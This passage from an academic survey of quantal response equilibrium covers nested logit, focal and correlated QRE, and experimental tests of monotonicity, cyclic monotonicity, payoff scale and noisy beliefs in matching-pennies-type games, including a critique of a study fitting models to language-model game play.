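Goeree and Louis offer a companion model for researchers who need a likelihood. In µ equilibrium, where µ is a list of probabilities and not the noise scale of the logit rule, choice probabilities depend only on how the actions rank. With two actions, a player takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + ε) and the worse one with probability ε/(1 + ε). When the two are tied, the player may choose any mixture between these. If both players of matching pennies have the same ε above 1/5, the solution is p = ε/(1 + ε) and q = 1/(1 + ε). As ε falls from 1 to 1/5, the solution moves in a straight line from uniform play to p = 1/6 and q = 5/6, passing through p = 1/4 and q = 3/4 when ε is 1/3. Below 1/5, the solution is the Nash equilibrium. If each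 player has a separate ε, the solutions fill the regular rectangle.

The model is easy to solve by hand and gives every outcome a likelihood at each positive ε. But it is another specific rule, and it ignores the size of the payoff difference between actions. A researcher who adopts it to obtain a likelihood gives up the main advantage of predicting a set, so the model works better as a supplement to the set than as a replacement.

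### Players of unequal skill

Player symmetry, like a common λ, is doubtful when people in one role have more experience than people in the other. Differences in precision like those Rogers and colleagues model violate symmetry only when the more precise people tend to be in one role.

Even random assignment may not be enough, because one role can be harder than the other. In matching pennies, Column only has to judge whether Row plays Up more than half the time, while Row has to judge whether Column plays Left more than a sixth of the time, which is less obvious. Column might therefore make fewer mistakes than Row at the same stakes. A rule that depends on expected payoffs alone can explain such a difference only by treating the two players differently.

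Friedman and Mauersberger use the rest of the regular set to describe such cases. They call one player less noisy than another if the first is at least as extreme and has no more at stake, with at least one of these comparisons strict. The points where one player is less noisy than the other are asymmetric QRE. Together with the two symmetric pieces, these points divide the regular rectangle of matching pennies into four parts.

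| Part of the regular rectangle | Condition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, more at stake for Row | q between 1 − p and 3p | 6/72 |
| Symmetric, more at stake for Column | q between 3p and 1 − p | 1/72 |
| Row less noisy | q above both 1 − p and 3p | 2/72 |
| Column less noisy | q below both 1 − p and 3p | 3/72 |

A researcher who expects Column to be the more skilled player can predict the last part in advance, which is a narrower prediction than symmetric QRE. A researcher without such an expectation has to allow for either player being less noisy, so the prediction is again the whole regular rectangle. The division can then still describe the data, since it shows which player appears noisier without assuming a formula for the noise. If roles are assigned at random and the same role appears noisier in many games, differences in skill between the people are an unlikely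 explanation, and it makes sense to examine how hard each role's decision is.

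## The case for letting similarity, salience and shared signals matter

Most of the rules discussed so far distinguish a player's actions only by their payoffs, and all of them have players choose independently. Some researchers think this leaves out too much. People can see that two actions are nearly the same, notice some actions before others, and sometimes react to a signal that other players also see.

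### Duplicated actions

Under logit, as under every regular rule, listing one of two equally good actions twice raises its total probability from 1/2 to 2/3. *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024) gives the usual example. Commuters prefer the car to the bus by 1.6 to 1, and the bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. If the modeller lists the two colours as separate options, the predicted ratio of car to bus falls to 0.8 to 1, although no journey is faster.

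In a game, the mistake also changes the opponent's predicted play. Suppose Row in matching pennies can play Up with either hand, and the modeller lists these as two actions. At λ = ln 3, Row's total probability of Up rises from 0.75 to 0.79, and Column's probability of Left falls from 0.25 to 0.22, because the modeller described Row's options in more detail. A rule can avoid this only by giving up continuity or monotonicity.

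### Nested logit

Nested logit gives up monotonicity. The modeller first sorts the actions into groups, called nests. Allen and Rehbeck derive the rule for games from a cost function that treats choices between groups and choices within a group differently. Let P_g be the total probability of group g, and let η_g be a weight between 0 and 1. With µ = 1/λ, the cost is

V(P) = µ Σ_g [ P_g ln P_g + η_g Σ_{j in g} P_j ln(P_j/P_g) ].

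The first term is the entropy penalty on the choice between groups, and the second is the entropy penalty on the choice within each group, scaled down by η_g. If every η_g is 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary entropy penalty and the rule is logit.

One can solve the player's problem in two steps. Within a group, the player chooses as a logit player with the higher precision λ/η_g would. Let S_g be the sum of exp(λu_k/η_g) over the actions in the group. The group is then worth (η_g/λ) ln S_g to the player, after subtracting the cost of choosing within it. Between groups, the player follows the logit rule with these values as payoffs. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

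P_j = [exp(λu_j/η_g)/S_g] × [S_g^η_g / Σ_h S_h^η_h],

where g is the group that contains j. The cost is convex, so an equilibrium exists by the same argument as for other cost functions.

Two identical copies in one group double S_g but multiply the group's weight by only 2^η. Against one equally good alternative, their total probability is 0.67 when η is 1, 0.59 when η is 1/2 and 0.52 when η is 0.1. It falls to 1/2 only as η approaches zero, and in that limit the player always picks the better of two grouped actions, however small the difference. A modeller could instead divide S_g by the number of actions in the group. Copies then have no effect at any η, but adding a bad action to a group lowers the whole group's probability.

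Nested logit also produces the substitution pattern one would expect from the seller who can charge 100, 101 or 160. Suppose the first two prices form one group, with η = 1/2 and λ = ln 3, and all three prices are equally profitable. If 100 then becomes more profitable by 1, the probability of 101 falls from 29% to 8%, while the probability of 160 falls only from 41% to 24%. Under ordinary logit, both would fall from 33% to 20%.

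The failure of monotonicity can be large. The next table uses λ = 1 and η = 1/2, with the same groups.

| Price | Expected payoff | Logit | Nested logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 101 | 2 | 23% | 10% |
| 160 | 1.5 | 14% | 17% |

The nested-logit seller charges 160 more often than 101, although 101 is more profitable. This seems reasonable, since a seller who considers 101 will usually notice that 100 is better, whereas 160 has no close substitute. This behavior seems to me more psychologically realistic than regular play, so I wouldn't call it a mistake that regular players avoid.

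The rule does not preserve monotonicity across groups, but within each group better actions are still chosen more often and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) still holds. Payoff shocks that are correlated within groups can generate the same choice probabilities, so raising one action's payoff never makes another action more likely. The shocks are no longer exchangeable, but the groups determine which ones are correlated.

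Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that favouring similar actions need not do lasting harm. In their model, people occasionally compare their action with someone else's, more often when the two actions are similar, and may switch if the other person's payoff is higher. An action that does well overall but badly within its group can then become less common relative to worse actions in other groups. Strictly dominated actions still die out, and if behaviour settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.

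Similarity affects how quickly dominated actions disappear. In one example, driving always beats one bus line by 1, but commuters look beyond their own group in only a quarter of their comparisons. The guaranteed rate at which that bus line disappears is a quarter of what it would be if they compared themselves with everyone. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that people who apply nested logit to their accumulated payoffs follow the same path. Dominated actions disappear in that setting because accumulated payoff differences can grow without limit, but they keep some probability under nested logit in a single game at a fixed precision.

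### Focal actions

Actions can also stand out for reasons unrelated to similarity. In *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, each player has a set F of focal actions and adds a bonus δ to the expected payoff of each of them before the payoff shocks arrive. The logit version makes the probability of action j proportional to

exp(λ(u_j + δ)) if j is in F, and exp(λu_j) otherwise.

Being focal therefore multiplies an action's odds against a non-focal one by e^(λδ). If every action is focal, or none is, the model reduces to ordinary logit. Because F and δ are fixed before anyone plays, a focal QRE is an ordinary QRE of a game in which each focal action's payoff is δ higher, so an equilibrium always exists.

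With a fixed list of actions, the bonus is equivalent to a payoff shock with a higher mean. The model departs from random utility when the focal set changes with the list. Under random utility with fixed shocks, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing another option whose payoff stays the same. But in many experiments on individual choice, people choosing between x and y pick y more often once the experimenter adds a decoy that is clearly worse than y but not clearly worse than x. There is evidence of this "attraction effect" in games too.

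If x and y are equally good and neither is focal, a logit player chooses each half the time. If a decoy worth 1 less is added and makes y focal, with a bonus of 1, then at λ = ln 3 the probability of y rises to 69%, while x gets 23% and the decoy 8%. The same model can explain choice overload, in which people offered many options sometimes fall back on a default more often than people offered few. This can happen if the default becomes focal when the list gets long.

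*The Focal Luce Model* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) bases the individual choice rule on a weaker version of IIA and shows how to recover focal sets from choice frequencies. For instance, if a player chooses one action more often than another that is at least as good, the first must be focal and the second non-focal.

The main application to games uses the two asymmetric versions of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt ran in 2001. The games differ only in Row's payoff from Up when Column plays Left, which is 32 in the first game and 4.4 in the second. The focal model treats Up as focal in the first game and Down as focal in the second, with the same λ and δ in both.

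| | Observed | Logit, λ = 0.63 | Focal logit, λ = 0.42, δ = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, payoff 32 | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| Left, payoff 32 | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Up, payoff 4.4 | 8% | 35% | 8% |
| Left, payoff 4.4 | 80% | 68% | 81% |

The focal model fits much better than logit. Its Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, is 73.4, compared with 89.3 for logit. But this comparison overstates the evidence for focal actions, because logit with separate precisions of about 3.8 for Row and 0.43 for Column also has two parameters and has a criterion of about 74.4. Row reacts more strongly than a common λ allows, but the data don't establish why. The focal explanation has the advantage that it doesn't require people in one role to be nine times as precise as people in the other.

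Other examples in the paper appear to violate monotonicity. In one game, Row could take a safe 4 or an action worth 4.8 on average, and 57% took the safe option. The focal model can match the data exactly, but it uses two parameters to match two frequencies, and moderate risk aversion would also explain the choice. In another game, 59% of Row players chose Up, which is the better action only if Column plays Left more than a third of the time. Column played Left 33% of the time, which is too close to that threshold to tell whether monotonicity failed.

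The model becomes more informative when a rule determines the focal set from payoffs, and the paper proposes one based on regret. An action's maximum regret is the largest amount by which another action could have beaten it. The action is focal if its maximum regret is no more than the average across the player's actions. When each player has two actions, this rule selects whichever action does better against an opponent who plays each action half the time, or both if they tie. In that case, the effect of focality is hard to distinguish from a tendency to treat opponents as random.

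The rule predicts behaviour well in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each claim a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player with the higher claim also pays a penalty to the other. With a penalty of 180, only 180 and 181 are focal, and most people claimed about 180. With a penalty of 5, the focal claims run from 240 to 300, and most people claimed about 300.

The rule does less well in a game devised by David Kreps. About two thirds of subjects chose an action that is part of no Nash equilibrium. Its largest possible regret is 2, against 14, 29 and 30 for the alternatives, so it is correctly focal under the rule. The action with a regret of 14 is also focal, because 14 is below the average of 18.75, but only 8% chose it. A quarter chose the action with a regret of 29, which isn't focal.

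Focal QRE drops monotonicity and label independence, but the logit version allows only two bonus levels, zero and δ, so IIA still holds among focal actions and among non-focal actions. The logit version doesn't solve the duplicates problem, since copies of an action still add to its total probability.

### Shared signals

So far we have assumed that each player's noise is independent of everyone else's. That assumption fails if players react to something they can all see. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. With a logit precision of 2.75, there is one equilibrium in which each player chooses A 90% of the time and another in which each chooses B 90% of the time. If they watch the same coin and use the first equilibrium on heads and the second on tails, each chooses A half the time overall, but they match 82% of the time, not the 50% predicted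 by multiplying their separate frequencies.

Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium (1974) lets players coordinate through signals. A device draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. *Quantal Correlated Equilibrium in Normal Form Games* (Černý, An and Zhang, 2022) replaces the perfectly rational players with noisy ones. Every QRE is also a quantal correlated equilibrium, and the concept approaches correlated equilibrium as the noise disappears. Correlation can also enter through the payoff shocks, as in Ui's *Correlated Quantal Responses and Equilibrium Selection* (2001).

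Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, take a different route and drop the individual choice rule altogether. Let ρ be a joint distribution over combinations of actions. For each recommended action a and alternative b, calculate the player's average gain from switching to b, multiplied by the probability that the device recommends a:

R(a→b) = Σ ρ(a, c) [u(b, c) − u(a, c)],

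where the sum runs over the other players' actions c. Correlated equilibrium requires every such gain to be zero or less. Correlated QRE allows gains up to a slack γ_a ≥ 0, which can differ by player and action. From all the joint distributions that satisfy these limits, it selects the one with the highest entropy.

The prediction exists and is unique. Any Nash equilibrium satisfies the limits, because players who use only best actions have nothing to gain by switching, so the set of permitted distributions is non-empty. The set is also closed, bounded and convex, and entropy is strictly concave, so entropy has exactly one maximum on it. With zero slack the prediction is the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, and with enough slack it is uniform play.

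In matching pennies with a slack of 1 for every action, the model predicts that Row plays Up 54% of the time and Column plays Left 43% of the time. It predicts Up and Left together 27% of the time, but independent players with these frequencies would reach that combination only 23% of the time. So the model predicts correlation even when the players share no signal. It also doesn't include ordinary logit as a special case. The logit equilibrium at λ = ln 3 makes Up and Right the most common combination. At those frequencies, Row can gain by switching only from Down, and Column only from Left. Limits on those two gains can never make Up and Right more common than Down and Right.

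To fit the model, Zhao and colleagues search over slacks. They compute the highest-entropy distribution for each candidate and keep the slacks whose prediction is closest to the observed joint frequencies. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit. The human data come from twelve two-player, two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran with 108 groups of subjects. For the AI data, Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six older OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and ran further games with more actions or players.

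| Data | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, twelve games | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Pairs of AI models, same games | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI, same games | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Three AI models, one game | 0.495 | 0.632 |

These averages overstate the new model's advantage. It has four slacks in each of the twelve games, even though three free probabilities are enough to describe the joint behaviour. Logit has one parameter. All the comparisons also use the same data for fitting and evaluation. A restricted version with one slack for everyone gives a fairer comparison with logit. On the human data, its average divergence is 0.0072, against 0.0093 for logit, and it fits better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one.

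The AI data can't show whether shared signals matter, because each model made a single decision without a history, a public signal or any information about which model it was facing. Zhao and colleagues constructed the human–AI rows by multiplying human and AI frequencies, not by observing interactions, so the two players are independent by design. Logit fits these rows better.

They also report a large advantage for correlated QRE over logit in seven two-player games with three to seven actions, but two of the logit results can't be best fits. In a game where each player has three actions, the reported average divergence for logit is 10.6. Logit with λ = 0 predicts uniform play, which has a divergence of at most ln 9, or about 2.2, from any data on nine outcomes. The logit result for a game with five actions per player has the same problem. In the remaining five games, the average divergences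 are 1.14 for correlated QRE and 1.20 for logit.

### Choosing groups, focal sets and signals in advance

One objection is that a researcher who picks the groups, focal sets or signals after seeing the data can explain anything. This is true of focal sets in small games. When two players have two actions each and separate bonuses, focal logit can match any positive choice frequencies at any positive λ. For each player, the modeller makes focal whichever action is chosen more often than payoffs alone would predict, then adjusts its bonus to fit. In these games, focal logit is as empty as QRE with unrestricted payoff shocks, which Haile and colleagues proved can also fit any choice frequencies.

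The objection is weaker against nested logit. In a game with two actions, grouping them only changes the precision, and in larger games a worse action is never chosen more often than a better one in its own group. Correlated QRE also excludes some behaviour, such as the logit equilibrium above, but its slacks come only from the data.

Defenders reply that the researcher can specify these features beforehand from the description of the game. Some prices are closer together than others, bus lines share a mode of transport, and the regret rule requires only the payoff table. An experimenter also knows whether players saw a common signal. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* adds that, with the shock distribution held fixed, data from two games with two actions each can reject the logit version.

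I find this reply convincing for duplicates and signals, where the facts are usually clear, but less convincing elsewhere. Allen and Rehbeck illustrate groups with a prisoner who can say nothing, deny involvement or accuse a partner. They group the first two actions as loyal, but one could just as well group the last two as talking to the police. The regret rule also leaves the modeller some discretion. To address the rule's wrong prediction in Kreps's game, the paper suggests a stricter threshold, set by a new parameter, that would exclude the unpopular action. This might improve the rule, but testing it requires new games.

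Experiments could settle some of this directly. An experimenter could add a second button for the same action, or rename the actions, without changing any payoffs. Regular rules predict that the extra button will raise the action's total share, while nested logit with a small η predicts almost no change. The experimenter could also show a coin flip to both players in some rounds and to neither in others. If shared signals cause the correlation between the players' actions, it should appear only in the rounds with the coin flip.

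## What laboratory play says about the assumptions

Existing experiments test several of the assumptions researchers disagree about. Most use variants of matching pennies, where neither player has an obviously right action and small changes in payoffs change the predictions.

### Responses to one's own payoff

The own-payoff effect is the best-established finding. Jack Ochs ran asymmetric matching pennies experiments in 1995, and later experimenters have repeatedly found the effect. In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) had 100 participants in Vienna each play 200 matching pennies games against randomly changing opponents. Each player had one action that could win a prize that varied from €10 to €48. All other payoffs were €8 or €16, and each participant was paid for one randomly chosen game.

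When a player's own prize rose by €10, the odds of choosing the action that could win it rose by about 31% in one role and 68% in the other. Nash equilibrium predicts no such change. Players also reacted to their opponent's prize, as both Nash equilibrium and QRE predict.

These results count against Nash equilibrium and rare trembles that ignore payoffs. They don't help choose between QRE choice rules, because every responsive rule predicts the effect in matching pennies.

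### Regular and symmetric QRE

Monotonicity gives sharper predictions within each game. Friedman and Mauersberger compared three theories with data from sixteen matching pennies games, twelve from Selten and Chmura (2008) and four from McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber (2000). For each game and theory, they tested the prediction closest to the observed frequencies. The table gives distances in the unit square of possible outcomes.

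| | Logit QRE | Symmetric QRE | Regular QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the square that the theory allows | 0 (a curve) | 7.6% | 18.3% |
| Average distance to data, Selten and Chmura | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Average distance to data, McKelvey and colleagues | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.000 |
| Games with a distance of 0.00 after rounding | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Games that reject the theory at the 5% level | 11 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 |

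All three fit much better than Nash equilibrium, whose average distance is 0.147. Regular QRE allows less than a fifth of the square on average, yet it contains or nearly contains the data in 13 games. Play in these games is therefore largely consistent with monotonicity.

The evidence for symmetry depends on the experiment. Selten's measure corrects for the size of the predicted set. If each game that doesn't reject a theory counts as a success, symmetric QRE scores 0.68 on this measure in the Selten and Chmura games, and regular QRE scores 0.65. In the other four games, symmetric QRE scores only 0.15 and regular QRE scores 0.81.

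In all four of those games, the player whose payoffs are symmetric appears less noisy than the other. Like Column in the running example, this player faces the easier decision. Friedman and Mauersberger therefore favour complexity as the explanation and cite evidence that people with symmetric payoffs choose best responses more often even when the expected gain is the same. If they are right, the data are evidence against every rule that depends only on expected payoffs and is the same for all players, including logit with a common precision.

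Risk aversion could produce the same pattern. A player who values a large prize at less than its face amount has less at stake than the payoff table shows, and so less reason to choose precisely. Haile and colleagues note that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected independent and identically distributed shocks in an asymmetric matching pennies game, but could fit the data once they added a risk-aversion parameter. An experimenter could separate the effects of complexity and risk aversion by enlarging one player's prize without making the decision harder, but these sixteen games weren't designed to do that.

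Goeree and Louis ran experiments on M equilibrium, including games with a single pure-strategy Nash equilibrium but several M equilibria. Subjects did have coordination problems in those games. Subjects' choices give little reason to prefer M equilibrium to regular QRE, because regular QRE allows almost the same choices, so their stated beliefs are more informative.

### Cyclic monotonicity

Additive shocks with a fixed distribution imply cyclic monotonicity for cycles of any length. The general condition follows from W(u), the expected value of the best action including its shock, which is convex and has the choice probabilities as its slopes. Because W lies above its tangents, for any two games m and m + 1,

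W(uᵐ⁺¹) ≥ W(uᵐ) + Σ_j (u_jᵐ⁺¹ − u_jᵐ)P_jᵐ,

where the superscripts label the games.

Now go through several games and return to the first. Adding up the inequalities cancels every W and leaves

Σ_m Σ_j (u_jᵐ⁺¹ − u_jᵐ)P_jᵐ ≤ 0.

The condition uses only observed choice frequencies and the expected payoffs they imply. With three or more actions, data can satisfy it for every pair of games but violate it for a longer cycle of games.

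*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* applies the condition to four card games played by 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. Each player picks card 1, card 2 or a joker. Only Row's payoffs differ between the games. The four games give 20 distinct cycles for each role, so there are 40 inequalities in total. The test statistic sums the squared violations, each measured relative to its sampling error.

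The pooled data reject the model, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. The entire statistic comes from Row's choices, and Column's choices violate none of the inequalities.

The published frequencies show what went wrong. Two of the games differ only in Row's payoff when both players pick card 1, which is 10 in the first game and 20 in the second.

| Row's action | Share, first game | Expected payoff, first game | Share, second game | Expected payoff, second game |
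|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 27% | 16.2 | 47% | 17.8 |
| Card 2 | 35% | 16.5 | 22% | 19.7 |
| Joker | 38% | 17.3 | 31% | 17.3 |

When card 1 became more valuable, Row played it much more often. Column also played card 1 more often, 49% of the time instead of 33%, because it does well against Row's card 1. Card 2 then became Row's best action because it earns 30 against Column's card 1. Yet Row played card 2 less than before, and less than either alternative. Multiplying the change in each card's payoff by the change in how often Row played it, then adding the results, gives about −0.09. Under the model, this sum must be at least zero.

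These shares violate cyclic monotonicity, so no additive model with a fixed shock distribution can produce them, and neither can any cost function that stays fixed across games. Regular rules fail too, because Row chose the best action least often in the second game. The shape of the noise is therefore probably not the problem. Row players may have had wrong beliefs, noticing their own higher payoff without anticipating how Column would respond.

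Column's success is informative because Column's own payoffs never changed. Haile and colleagues had suggested testing for a fixed shock distribution in this situation, where the assumption is easiest to defend, and the pooled data for Column are consistent with it. Another possible explanation for Row's play is that the shock distribution changed with Row's payoffs, but this alone would not explain why the best card was the least popular unless the shocks also favoured some cards over others.

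Comparisons between games also partly compare different subjects, because subjects in the first session played two of the four games, those in the second played another pair, and only those in the third played all four. Subjects also switched between the roles of Row and Column, so a test of the pooled data assumes that everyone has the same shock distribution in both roles.

Testing subjects one at a time avoids this assumption. With each subject's own play in the other role as the measure of that subject's belief about opponents, the test rejects the model for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level and for 41 at the 20% level. With opponents' actual play as the measure, and the roles tested separately, it rejects the model for 7 subjects as Row and 16 as Column. With the beliefs that subjects reported, it rejects the model for 5 of 59 as Row and 10 of 61 as Column.

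The published abstract of *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* describes this as a failure to reject quantal response for over half of the subjects. That is weaker support than it sounds, because each subject made at most 20 choices per game, split between two roles, and erratic choices could easily pass the test with so little data. Differences between people could still plausibly explain part of the pooled rejection, but these individual results can't show that most people follow the model.

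Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation here. Replacing each payoff x with x^(1−r), for values of r from 0 to 0.99, left the pooled results the same and hardly changed the number of individuals rejected. The payoffs in these games are similar enough that a concave utility function makes little difference.

### Relaxing the logit rule and linear utility

Hoelzemann and colleagues collected 200 choices from each participant, enough for a better test of individuals. They let the utility of money and the error distribution take almost any shape but kept both fixed across games.

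The test fits the model to all the games but lets choices in a middle range of prizes deviate from it. If QRE is correct, allowing these deviations should improve the fit only by chance. The pooled test has six extra parameters, so a statistic above 12.6 rejects the model at the 5% level.

| Utility of money | Error distribution | Statistic, pooled data | Participants for whom the test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
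| Linear | Logistic | 246 | 70% |
| Free | Logistic | 182 | about 50% |
| Linear | Free | 95 | about 50% |
| Free | Free | 94 | 30% |

The conventional model, with linear utility and logit choice, does worst. In the pooled data, dropping the logistic distribution matters much more than dropping linear utility. When the error distribution is unrestricted, allowing a flexible utility function reduces the statistic by only 1. The estimated utility function is close to a straight line up to about €40.

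Even the most flexible version of QRE fails in the pooled data, but with 10,000 choices per role the test can detect small departures. Hoelzemann and colleagues also measured fit on a scale from 0, for random choice, to 100%, for a flexible statistical description of the data. Both versions with a free error distribution score above 90%. They also predict best when estimated on half of the participants and applied to the other half. QRE thus describes most of the variation in play, although it isn't exactly right.

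Compared with a logistic distribution of equal variance, the estimated distribution has more small errors, more very large ones and fewer in between. A population of logit players with different precisions would produce this shape, because the precise players would make mostly small errors and the imprecise ones would make the large ones. The result is therefore evidence against all players sharing the same logit rule, but only indirect evidence against each player following a logit rule with their own precision.

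Results for individuals address that question more directly. The test still rejects about half of the participants when errors are logistic and utility is free, and 30% when the error distribution is also free. Some of these rejections must be false, because in simulations with 200 choices per person, the flexible test rejected about 8% to 13% of quantal responders at the 5% level. But the gap between 50% and 30% suggests that logit is wrong for some individuals as well.

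The simulations also show how easily a wrong auxiliary assumption can lead a researcher to reject QRE when players follow it. Hoelzemann and colleagues generated 2,000 choices per role from risk-averse players who follow QRE. A test that used the correct error distribution but assumed linear utility rejected QRE in at least 94% of the simulated datasets at the 5% level. A test that used the correct utility function but assumed logit when the errors were not logistic rejected QRE in 33% or 100% of datasets, depending on the shape of the errors.

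In the estimates, participants overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3 on average, which contradicts rules that ignore labels. A player with this bias will sometimes choose a slightly worse action more often than a better one, so exchangeability and monotonicity both fail near a tie. But the top action also had the variable prize. Participants may have been drawn to the prize instead of the position, and that would be closer to the idea of a focal action. Randomising the screen order would separate the two explanations.

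*Quantal response equilibrium with a continuum of types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2025) has since extended nonparametric tests beyond finite games. It characterises all QRE in a class of two-action games where players' private information can vary continuously, and applies the resulting tests to data from the compromise game, which Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey ran in 2009.

### Changes in stakes

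With a fixed λ, the logit rule predicts that higher stakes bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber looked for this effect in their matching pennies experiment and did not find it.

*Stochastic Equilibria* (Friedman, 2022) lists other experiments on scale. Researchers found no effect in games with three or four actions, none of them dominated, in two-player betting games or in public goods games. They found effects in centipede games, where players take turns deciding whether to stop, in ultimatum games, where one player can refuse the other's offer, and in some games solvable by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. Friedman's impression is that the effects are usually small unless the change in scale is very large and the game requires several steps of reasoning.

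A small effect of payoff scale counts against logit and other translation-invariant rules with fixed parameters, since they all predict that scale has some effect. Making such a rule nearly scale-invariant doesn't solve the problem, because Friedman shows that a regular rule that satisfies either translation or scale invariance exactly, and the other nearly, predicts almost random play.

Evidence from other games is mixed. Haile and colleagues report that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested and rejected a fixed shock distribution in their 2002 auction study. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong found in 2004 that a fixed distribution predicts poorly across games, and suggested that the errors vary with the scale of payoffs. By contrast, in 1999 Monica Capra and co-authors explained behaviour in the traveller's dilemma with a single distribution, even though claims changed greatly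 with the size of the penalty.

These findings are compatible if a fixed distribution works when a treatment changes the incentives within a game but not its overall scale. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, the penalty changes while the range of possible claims stays the same. Moving from one type of game to another usually changes the scale, the difficulty and the subjects at once, so if a fixed distribution fails across games, researchers can't tell from the failure alone which change matters. Haile and colleagues also note that the best-fitting distribution often changes as players gain experience.

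Larger stakes can also change people's attitude to risk. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury had subjects choose between lotteries and found that they became more cautious when real payoffs were multiplied by up to 90. A change in choices at higher stakes may therefore reflect curved utility, so an experiment on noise needs to measure both noise and the curvature of utility. The change may also reflect differences in λ between people, since a single λ fitted to a mixed population falls as stakes rise even if each person's λ is constant.

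### Logit and power rules in a pricing game

The power rule avoids the problem with scale because it depends only on ratios of payoffs, but its predictions can differ qualitatively from logit's. In *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019) show that when sellers of an identical good compete on price, adding sellers lowers the average posted price under the power rule but can raise it under logit.

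The reason is easiest to see when prices lie between 0 and 1, costs are zero and one buyer purchases from the cheapest seller. If there are n sellers and each charges more than p with probability G(p), a price of p earns

p × G(p)ⁿ⁻¹

on average. With very many sellers, this is close to zero at every price. A logit seller responds to differences in payoff, which are now tiny, and so chooses almost uniformly. The average posted price approaches 1/2. If λ is large, two logit sellers would instead undercut each other to a price near zero, so adding competitors raises the average price.

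A seller who follows the power rule responds to ratios. High prices now earn a much smaller fraction of what low prices earn, even though all the amounts are small. As long as λ(n − 1) is below 1, the equilibrium has the formula

G(p) = (1 − p^(λ+1))^(1/(1 − λ(n−1))).

At λ = 1/4, the average price is 0.49 with two sellers, 0.40 with three and 0.26 with four.

This theoretical result doesn't establish which rule people follow, but it shows that the choice of rule can change the direction of a prediction. In matching pennies, by contrast, logit and the linear rule were hard to tell apart. Experiments that change only the number of sellers can distinguish the two rules if λ stays the same. If researchers estimate a new λ for each market size, logit can fit falling prices too. Bayer and colleagues observe that researchers often choose between the rules for convenience or because one fits their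 data better.

### Noise in beliefs

All the rules so far add noise to the choice of action and assume that beliefs are correct. Friedman develops the opposite model, noisy belief equilibrium, in which beliefs are random and players always choose the best action given their belief. The two main conditions are that beliefs shift in the same direction as the opponent's behaviour and that they are equally likely to be too high or too low.

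In matching pennies, Row then plays Up whenever Row's belief about the probability of Left is above 1/6. If the true probability is above 1/6, more than half of Row's possible beliefs are too, so Row plays Up more than half the time, as monotonicity requires in a regular QRE. The same reasoning applies to Column, and Friedman proves that the two theories allow the same outcomes in any single game of this type. Choice frequencies from matching pennies therefore can't show whether the noise is in actions or beliefs.

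Noisy beliefs also explain the own-payoff effect. If the prize rises from 9 to X, the threshold falls from 1/6 to 2/(X + 3), so more beliefs lie above it. If all payoffs double, the threshold stays at 1/6 and predicted play doesn't change. The model therefore predicts an own-payoff effect but no scale effect, as McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found. In Friedman's comparisons, it fits individual games about as well as logit QRE and fits better across games of different scale.

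A modeller who assumes correct beliefs would mistake this noise for payoff shocks that grow with the stakes. Row's gain from Up is 12p − 2, so overestimating p by 0.1 makes Up look 1.2 better than it is. If all payoffs double, the same mistake makes it look 2.4 better. Noise in beliefs might therefore explain rejections of a fixed shock distribution.

If only beliefs are noisy, a player never chooses an action that is bad against every belief. People sometimes do, and a single such choice refutes the model. Friedman adds trembles to allow for these choices, so the model no longer puts all the noise in beliefs.

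### Experiments that ask for beliefs

Researchers can separate the two kinds of noise by asking people what they expect. Friedman and Ward (2019) did this in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, using matching pennies with six values of Row's prize, X. Row gets X for Up against Left, 20 for Down against Right and nothing otherwise. Column gets 20 in the two other cases. Subjects kept the same role throughout, faced each game several times and received no feedback.

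| Condition | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| An action is more common when its expected payoff, given beliefs, is higher (responsiveness) | holds | holds |
| The better action, given beliefs, is chosen more than half the time (monotonicity) | fails for some beliefs | holds |
| Beliefs move in the same direction as the opponent's behaviour | holds | holds |
| Beliefs are correct on average | slightly too close to 50-50 | much too extreme |

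Subjects responded to changes in the right direction, but the levels of their choices and beliefs were sometimes wrong. This evidence supports responsiveness more directly than the earlier experiments do, because it relates choices to the payoffs subjects themselves expected.

Monotonicity failed when the action with the higher expected payoff was also more likely to pay nothing. Suppose X is 80 and Row expects Left 30% of the time. Up has an expected payoff of 24 and Down has 14, but Up pays nothing 70% of the time. If Row values a payoff by its square root, Up has an expected utility of 2.7 and Down has 3.1, so Row prefers Down. Row would also choose Down, despite its lower expected payoff, at any other probability of Left between 20% and 33%.

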